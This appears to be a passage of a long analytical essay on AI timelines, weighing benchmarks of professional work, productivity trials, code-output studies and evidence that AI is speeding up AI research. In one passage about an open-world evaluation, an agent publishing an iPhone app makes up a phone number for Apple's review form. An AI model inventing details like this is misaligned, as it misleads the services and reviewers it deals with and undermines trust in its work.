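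Much of the gap probably comes from the type of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. Their index has far more design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Some of the agents' successes on it in 2025 were in writing reports and finding data, the sort of work GDPval contains. The greater length of the index's freelance projects is a poor explanation for the gap, since agents failed just as often on short ones.

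GDPval also gives agents detailed specifications, while the freelance briefs in the Remote Labor Index leave more for them to decide. For example, one brief asks for a 60-second animated advertisement that explains how a tree-care company works and builds trust in it. The agent gets a recorded voiceover and has to decide everything else, including what would make a viewer trust the company. The researchers did check that each brief and its files contained enough information to finish the project.

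The judging differs too. GDPval's raters chose between two pieces of work, whereas the judges of the freelance work had to say whether a client would accept the AI's version. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that GDPval results commonly come from GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model marks the work. OpenAI found that its own automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. That is a much smaller problem than the one on the Remote Labor Index, perhaps because a model can inspect a document more easily than a 3D design.

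OpenAI has since built a successor test, used internally, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on this test. We can't tell from a gain in points how close the model is to a professional, and outsiders can't easily check an internal test.

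Neither benchmark covers a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to correlate with real usefulness, but note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and any other work that involves dealing with clients or a team, so an agent could score 100% on it and still be a poor employee.

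### Newer tests of professional work

Agents' Last Exam, co-led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, has 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries. They include laying out a circuit board, pricing stock options and finding the fault in a failing payment system. Programs mark the results against hidden answers, which avoids lenient AI judges but limits the test to work that a program can check. Naam and Marcus both think AI looks best on this kind of work.

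In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the table in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, fully completing 45.9% of the tasks and scoring 77.4% with partial credit. The full-completion rate is usually more relevant to replacing a worker, because a circuit board with a quarter of its requirements missing may be useless. The partial-credit score is a better guide to how much an expert could save by taking over a draft. OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on this exam uses the partial-credit score, and the leaderboard counted only 113 of the 122 tasks for Fable.

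Even within office work, AI agents' success rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks, so no single percentage can represent how much professional work AI can do. GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6% of Agents' Last Exam using OpenAI's Codex harness. On MBABench 2.0, in which experts ask for financial models in spreadsheets, the best result was 15.8%, also from an Astra model in Codex.

In a test closer to a real job, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather the background information themselves, and Epoch AI held them to the standard it expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

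*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later test of six models, none of which met the employee standard. The two models in the title are at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and people may be strict about what counts as doing their own job. But the test included some of the newest models available, and its tasks included planning research projects, which matters more for short timelines than drawing floor plans does.

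METR's small 2025 trial suggested that people won't always accept code that passes automated tests. Other researchers have audited AI solutions to SWE-bench tasks by asking whether the software's maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would accept them. Maintainers can reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project, and automated tests rarely check for either problem.

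Kapoor and colleagues regard these audits as a partial remedy for the weaknesses of benchmarks. When maintainers review only the solutions that passed, an audit can lower a score but never raise it, so it can't correct a benchmark that understates AI's abilities.

### Can benchmarks understate ability?

Kapoor and colleagues argue in their May 2026 paper that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. They can be too high because test questions leaked or the agent was trained for the test. They can be too low because the agent failed for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. For example, a website may require proof that the user is human, a service may limit the number of requests, or a button may not respond. A person could clear such an obstacle in seconds, but researchers can't stand by to help on hundreds of tasks.

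Cost also limits what benchmarks can measure. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Nobody could afford to spend that much on every task in a large benchmark, so benchmarks usually measure average performance on a modest budget. But someone looking for early warning of a new ability wants to know the best an agent can do with ample resources.

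They propose open-world evaluations to find that out. Researchers give an agent one long, messy task, usually in the real world, and read the record of what it did instead of reducing the result to a score. They may step in when something unrelated to the skill being tested hinders the agent, provided they document the intervention.

In the first test, an agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Writing the code was the smaller part of the job, which also included signing the app digitally, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting the app through Apple's review. The agent succeeded in publishing the app, with one avoidable human intervention after it lost track of where it had stored some login details.

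The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on developing the app. Nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, which a simple script could do for almost nothing. On a benchmark with a budget of $30 per task, this agent might have run out of money while waiting and counted as a failure. However, it also made up a phone number for the review form, which a test that only checked for a published app would have missed.

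A single success shows that an agent can do a task, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first attempt. The permitted interventions also make it harder to tell how much the agent did alone. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge both problems and intend these evaluations to complement benchmarks. They make a good case that a low benchmark score doesn't prove an ability is far off, but an employer would still need to know the success rate.

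### Two readings of the Remote Labor Index

On the index, the best agent still fails about 84% of the projects, even with a day to work on each and another agent checking its output. The Center for AI Safety published three examples of Fable 5's work, including an engagement ring with clumsy prongs, and judged that a client would not have accepted any of them. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), by an industry analyst, lists completing entire remote projects unassisted among AI's "high-maturity" abilities, but the best agent's success rate is far too low to fit that description.

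For forecasting, it matters more that the top rate rose more than sixfold in under nine months. A percentage can't keep multiplying, and the remaining projects are probably harder, so it is more reasonable to project the odds of success (successes divided by failures) than the rate itself. The odds rose 7.3-fold, from 6/234 to 38/202, and another increase of that size would bring the automation rate to about 58% around spring 2027. Multiplying the rate itself by the same factor again would bring it to 100%. Both projections are probably too optimistic because they count the change in test conditions as progress in the models.

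How much the remaining failures count against a short timeline depends on whether the timeline is for AGI or for the automation of AI research. They are strong evidence that the agents tested in July were not AGI, in the sense of matching skilled people at most intellectual work. They are much weaker evidence about when AI will automate AI research, because that research involves little work like designing logos or animating advertisements.

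## Do the gains show up in workers' output and in firms' results?

Agents that fail most freelance projects on their own can still help the people who do that work. The best evidence on how much they help comes from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they produce. In the study that critics of short timelines cite most, AI made programmers slower.

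### METR's 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues ran a randomised trial at METR between February and June 2025, which they describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 participants were experienced developers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

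The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

and estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119. The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

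The main strength of METR's design is that developers defined each task before the coin flip. Earlier company trials counted output instead. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three of these trials, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, and found that developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, and the number of finished tasks can rise simply because people split their work into smaller pieces. This result and METR's may both be right, since less experienced developers gained most in the company trials and METR recruited experienced ones.

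Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model, checking its output or doing nothing on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and said the model lacked their unwritten knowledge of their projects.

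The slowdown therefore applies to experts working on mature code with the tools of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say that AI may well help developers in other settings, and that later models could speed up even this group. The developers' misjudgement is a more lasting problem for short timelines, because better models could end the slowdown without making people better at estimating their own gains. Several figures for speed-ups inside AI companies are also employees' own estimates.

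### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so on these numbers alone, AI may have made no difference.

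METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it.

Leaving one task out of a trial can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the trial measures no saving.

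METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier about which tasks they submitted. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR now considers its estimates unreliable measures of the real effect and is changing the study's design.

The follow-up and METR's interviews make it likely that AI was speeding up experienced open-source developers by early 2026, but they give little idea of how much. Neither critics nor supporters of short timelines can therefore treat the 19% slowdown or the 18% speedup as a measurement of current tools' effect.

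Surveys suggest larger gains. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with it, but to create only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. One likely reason for the gap is that people take on extra, less valuable work because AI makes it quick. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken too long, even though it hardly matters to the project.

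METR has some doubts about the value figures too. Its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more, and concluded that the two whose public output it could see had overstated their gains.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before merging. It did not limit spending on AI tools. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

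By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Some of that increase might have happened without AI. To separate out AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. In simplified form, their preferred model is

log(pull requests) = a_i + m_t + β₁ · (uses AI) + β₂ · log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

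where a_i is developer i's usual level and m_t captures anything that affected everyone in month t. Starting to use AI adds 0.11 to the logarithm. Accumulated use adds another 0.27 at the level developers had reached by April 2026. The sum is 0.38, and e^0.38 is 1.46, so their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%.

Even that is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare AI users only with colleagues who hadn't yet started give average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

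The developers don't seem to have reached the target by gaming it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas splitting work into more pull requests would have made it smaller. New features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how valuable the added code was.

Reviewers struggled to keep up because the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many. The company handed much of the work to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Developers undid merged changes no more often than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss slower damage, such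 as code that is hard to maintain because nobody understands it.

AI review doesn't appear to remove the extra review load. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 39% to 46% of the developers surveyed used AI to draft review comments that a person then handled, while only 13% to 23% let it comment on its own. The survey doesn't support the idea that reviewing with AI solves the volume problem, and interviews suggest that heavy volume drives people to try it. These are correlations, so AI review may still help somewhat.

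He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies are so keen on AI or so willing to pay for it. They also found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. That fits METR's 2025 result, since the participants in that study worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

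### How a large gain shrinks before release

Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced the gains through to finished software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each AI user with a similar developer from a year earlier. Together, the AI tools studied, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, increased commits (saved batches of changes) by 180%. But they increased the number of projects developers worked on by only 50%, and the number of releases (the packaged versions that users install) by only 30%.

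The table shows the increase at each stage for two kinds of tool, about half a year after developers adopted them.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

AI often writes longer code than necessary, which inflates the top row but can't explain why the gain is smaller for releases than for commits. People may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a programming tool that doesn't use AI. Its new users made 23% more commits, far less than the 109% increase for users of agents.

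The evidence on releases is weaker than the rest. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the increase for the other two agents in the study was close to zero, with wide margins of error. The developers who chose Claude Code may also have already been more skilled.

To explain the shrinkage, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain in which people must add something at every stage, such as reviewing a change or testing a release. With the values they estimated from autocomplete, a stage's output is roughly

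Y = (0.75 · X^(−3) + 0.25 · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the stage before and H is human effort, both set to 1 before AI arrives. The exponent of −3 reflects an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for more human effort. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 43%. Passing that through another stage leaves a gain of 25%, and a third stage leaves 17%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

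Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised. They chose its two values to fit the autocomplete results, so its good fit to those results isn't independent confirmation. For agents, the gains at the middle stages are larger than the model predicts. The researchers attribute this to agents also taking over some of the later work. If so, more of the gain should reach finished software as the tools improve.

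They also looked at whether anyone uses the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions more than doubled. But the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months didn't rise in any store. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or users may not find them among so many others, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

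### Adoption, earnings and revenue

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did, and that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Companies' profits have changed less. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings was flat at 37%. Adoption can grow quickly without affecting earnings, because a person can use AI every week for small conveniences that never show up in a company's accounts. Competition can also lead firms to pass the benefit on to customers as lower prices, so earnings may understate what AI contributes.

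The best evidence on the other side is the revenue of AI companies, such as Anthropic's, which has grown roughly tenfold each year. This is good evidence that many customers find AI worth its price, but a poor measure of how fast its usefulness is growing, because spending can grow much faster than the output it buys. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Some of that spending replaced Cursor, which the company dropped in February, so its total AI spending rose less steeply. Even at $856 a month, Claude Code costs far less than a developer's salary, so a modest gain in useful work could pay for it.

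### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects lag behind its abilities because three processes happen at different speeds: inventing better AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products. A laboratory can release a much better model within months, but a hospital or a bank may need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators.

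Electricity is one of their main examples. Factories gained little from it for decades after the first power stations opened, and the large gains came only when owners redesigned the whole factory floor around electric motors. He and colleagues make a similar comparison with the office computers of the 1970s to 1990s, which brought gains late and only where firms also reorganised their work.

Slow adoption can also slow the improvement of AI systems. Driverless cars get better partly by driving on real roads, but regulators won't allow large numbers of unreliable cars onto those roads to gain experience. This is less of an obstacle for programming agents, which can practise on a computer.

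### Slow organisations or weak AI?

If organisations are the main obstacle, the gains from an unchanged tool should grow as people learn to work with it, whereas if the AI is the obstacle, the gains should jump when a better model comes out. In a study by He and colleagues, gains grew with use, but the researchers couldn't separate this from improvements in the models over the same months. When they tested a made-up release date, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

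Demirer and colleagues have better evidence on this point. They followed developers who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The gain in commits fell and levelled off over the following months, then rose sharply once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Among early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model hardly changed, the gain didn't grow after an initial spike. This suggests that AI quality was the tighter limit on how much code people wrote. The evidence is weaker for whole companies, because the study followed individual developers for only about 30 weeks and a reorganisation like the factories' takes much longer.

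Later in the process, both AI's limitations and the way firms are organised seem to matter. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports Demirer's view that people still do some of the remaining technical tasks because AI does them badly. Demirer also recommends smaller teams and less red tape around approvals, which would help even if AI never improved.

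Slow adoption alone is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks ability. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence, because no manager or regulator prevented Claude Fable 5 from attempting the freelance projects it failed. The app-store figures are much less informative about ability, because people have limited time for apps, however good the new ones are.

Someone who expects AGI soon can accept most of this evidence, because AGI forecasts are about what AI can do rather than how soon people use it. A forecast that AI will automate AI research depends on adoption by only a few companies, which build the tools and have strong reasons to use them. Slow adoption elsewhere would affect that forecast mainly by leaving those companies less money for computing power.

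But a forecaster can't blame every bottleneck on slow organisations. AI that matched skilled people at most intellectual work could also review pull requests, test software and work out what users want. If companies still need people for these jobs because AI does them badly, they don't yet have AGI, however much code their AI writes. If they need people only because the law requires a human signature, that isn't evidence that AGI is far off.

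## Is AI speeding up AI research enough to support a short timeline?

Most of the sceptical evidence so far comes from outside the AI companies. But the shortest timelines depend mainly on what happens inside them, because AI that speeds up AI research brings every later milestone forward. For instance, if METR's time horizon doubled every four months, it would take 28 months to grow from 16 hours to a working year. If AI doubled the pace of progress throughout, this would take 14 months. If each improvement in AI also sped up the next one, it would take even less time.

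The statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case in 1965, in which a machine far more intelligent than people could design even better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The usual objection is that AI helps with only part of the research.

### The work that AI doesn't speed up

Suppose AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 40% unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 40 + 60/10 = 46 days, so the whole goes only 2.2 times faster. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, is

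S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that share goes, and S is the overall speed-up. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, S would be only 2.5. If AI made 90% of the work ten times faster, S would be 5.3, so extending AI to more of the work helps more than making it faster at the work it already does.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review of that code became the constraint. Computing power is another constraint, because researchers with more ideas still have to wait for chips to test them on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs.

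But the same formula can also support a short timeline if overall progress has been measured. If AI speeds up 60% of the work and research as a whole goes twice as fast, that 60% must be going six times faster. The bottleneck objection is therefore strong against a forecast based on how fast AI writes code, but much weaker against direct evidence that models are improving faster, because measured progress already includes the effect of any bottlenecks.

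### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

In June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. Cunningham and colleagues add that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Both figures measure code rather than progress, and large increases in code lead to much smaller increases in finished software.

The company's R&D Automation Index, published in September, covers more of the research process. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no person in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that at level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads": it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

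According to Anthropic's own index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can't check the ratings, which could be inflated if the models' scoring is too generous.

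The index also doesn't measure how much time Claude saves. If the 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from speeding up the rest of the work, most of which people still direct closely.

OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had met this goal. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had stepped in at least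 once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than these measures suggest.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, broke down the agents' unaided success rate by type of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The company also asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, to a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

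The headcount answer gives a rough estimate of uplift. If 60% of a team with agents would get as much done as the whole team without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done with agents. Anthropic's staff put their speed-up at about 12x. The questions differ, and people may be reluctant to give up colleagues, so the true gap between the companies is probably smaller. But a sevenfold difference is a good reason to reduce a self-reported 12x substantially before using it in a forecast.

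### Has progress itself sped up?

In August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it didn't believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It had therefore found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI. METR tested that claim and found in November that progress had roughly doubled.

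These findings conflict less than they seem. METR's estimate describes October, after Anthropic had built better models, and compares the pace of progress with a year earlier. AI caused only part of the difference. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. METR's range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times, so AI's effect could be well above or below 1.7.

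80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains how METR settled on AI as the main cause of the acceleration. More hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR didn't think any of them could explain why it had lasted. This is a reasonable argument by elimination, though the redactions make it hard to check.

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published before METR's report, Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's September chart of agents' success on real research tasks as flat. A flat trend would be surprising if AI's improvements were already strongly accelerating further improvements. But OpenAI describes the chart as showing that success rates generally rose between January and July.

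The November update makes it hard to argue that progress has been flat. Between March and October, agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the length of task they can complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

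That is progress on real work, but it isn't necessarily an acceleration, since METR's horizon was already doubling every seven months or faster. It is also compatible with Naam's later complaint that task length at 80% success had grown slowly since June. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded for its September figures, and AI judges were too generous to newer models on the Remote Labor Index.

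### How strong does the feedback have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by a METR researcher, try to calculate when AI would keep improving itself at an accelerating rate without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. AI that can do research is not enough to produce it, because the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

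In their simplified model, the feedback loop has three links, and acceleration sustains itself if

r · u · k > 1

Here r is the growth rate of the efficiency of AI methods divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The second term, k, is the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index gains when efficiency grows 2.7-fold, which is about 6.5. The third, u, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra index point. With these values of r and k, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

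Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume AI gave no speed-up then and use the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported this spring. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), less than the 15% needed. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although the loops seem to be strengthening.

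They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which makes the conclusion safer. But two other inputs could reverse it:

- They take the efficiency of methods to triple each year, and also cite an estimate of tenfold. With that estimate, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, below their 9%.
- Anthropic's staff reported a further threefold gain between April and October. If the index rose 7.5 points in that time, its usual pace, that is about 15% per point, right at the threshold. If Anthropic's models improved twice as fast as that, it is about 8%.

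The staff estimates come from different surveys, so the second calculation is very rough. Together they suggest that nobody outside the companies can tell whether AI is speeding up AI research enough to support a short timeline.

A feedback loop that falls short of this condition can also shorten a timeline a lot. At 9% per point, the product r · u · k is about 0.56. An extra 1% of research effort improves the models enough to add another 0.56%, which adds another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. In this model, feedback too weak to sustain itself could eventually more than double the effect of hiring researchers or buying chips for experiments. METR's finding that progress has doubled is therefore compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, and neither implies that an explosion has begun.

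Acceleration could also come in spurts. If a program runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed, for example, AI can make it at most twice as fast on that chip. Amdahl's law also limits gains from better training methods, because the parts of the process that AI doesn't improve still take as long as before. If AI perfected half of a training process and left the other half alone, efficiency would double and then stop improving.

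Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a limit set by the "generation time", the time it takes to complete one round of the loop. Growth can't become infinite by a fixed date unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If building and testing each new generation took three months, there could be only four rounds a year, even if every round brought a larger gain than the last. This counts against the *AI 2027* curve on which time horizons become infinite within a few years. It counts less against the forecast of an automated researcher by 2028, because Ord also finds that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite by a fixed date.

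### Two research questions and two rejections

Agents are best at the engineering part of AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do the rest. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate credits for running experiments. Those researchers then reviewed its work as they would any submission.

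One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. The agents completed all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, much like the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When its own AI reviewer kept rejecting drafts of the paper, the agent added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

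Beforehand, twelve of the study's collaborators gave a median 30% chance that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, since 9 of the 11 who answered a question about it expected the agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, also worked on the study. But the papers broke the conference's page limit and reached conclusions that didn't follow from their evidence, so bias is unlikely to explain both rejections. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness had a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, and stronger models have come out since.

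It is less clear how much this weakness would slow the companies down. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a well-defined measure. If little of it does, agents could speed it up a great deal while people supply the judgement. The weakness may also be shrinking. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with Claude's, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview came out ahead 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. But choosing the next step in a project is easier than knowing when to abandon it, and the agents in the study were bad at knowing when to stop.

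### The case that the loop has begun

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement (RSI) "is starting to happen across the industry". The newsletter post *2027* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and reports that OpenAI has rated its newest Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement.

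These people have an interest in making their products look powerful. But Amodei used the essay to call for government regulation and a broader slowdown (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). In the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A slowdown would cost their companies money, so salesmanship alone doesn't explain the warnings well.

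Pachocki and Jack Clark also joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in a September paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to the magazine Exame, the paper says some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will automate research projects that take months. Hinton and Bengio are academics who helped to invent deep learning, so the concern isn't confined to company staff. The date is still uncertain because it comes from extending a trend.

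There is now enough evidence that AI speeds up AI research that a forecast of automated AI research by 2028 no longer depends on an unobserved feedback loop. The evidence is weaker support for a short AGI timeline, because the speed-up may be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI is more likely to accelerate soon in work with easily checked results, such as software and mathematics, than across the economy. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI can't become good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow, expensive work in the real world.

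On that view, an automated laboratory could keep improving its methods and still lack most of the knowledge needed to run a building site. Cunningham and colleagues reply that a system built to improve benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and would then need much less experience of each new job.

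## What dates do sceptical forecasters give, and how do they reach them?

The largest surveys of AI researchers and forecasters put AGI in the 2040s or around 2050, roughly two decades later than the AI Futures Project does. Part of that gap comes from different definitions of AGI, and part from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

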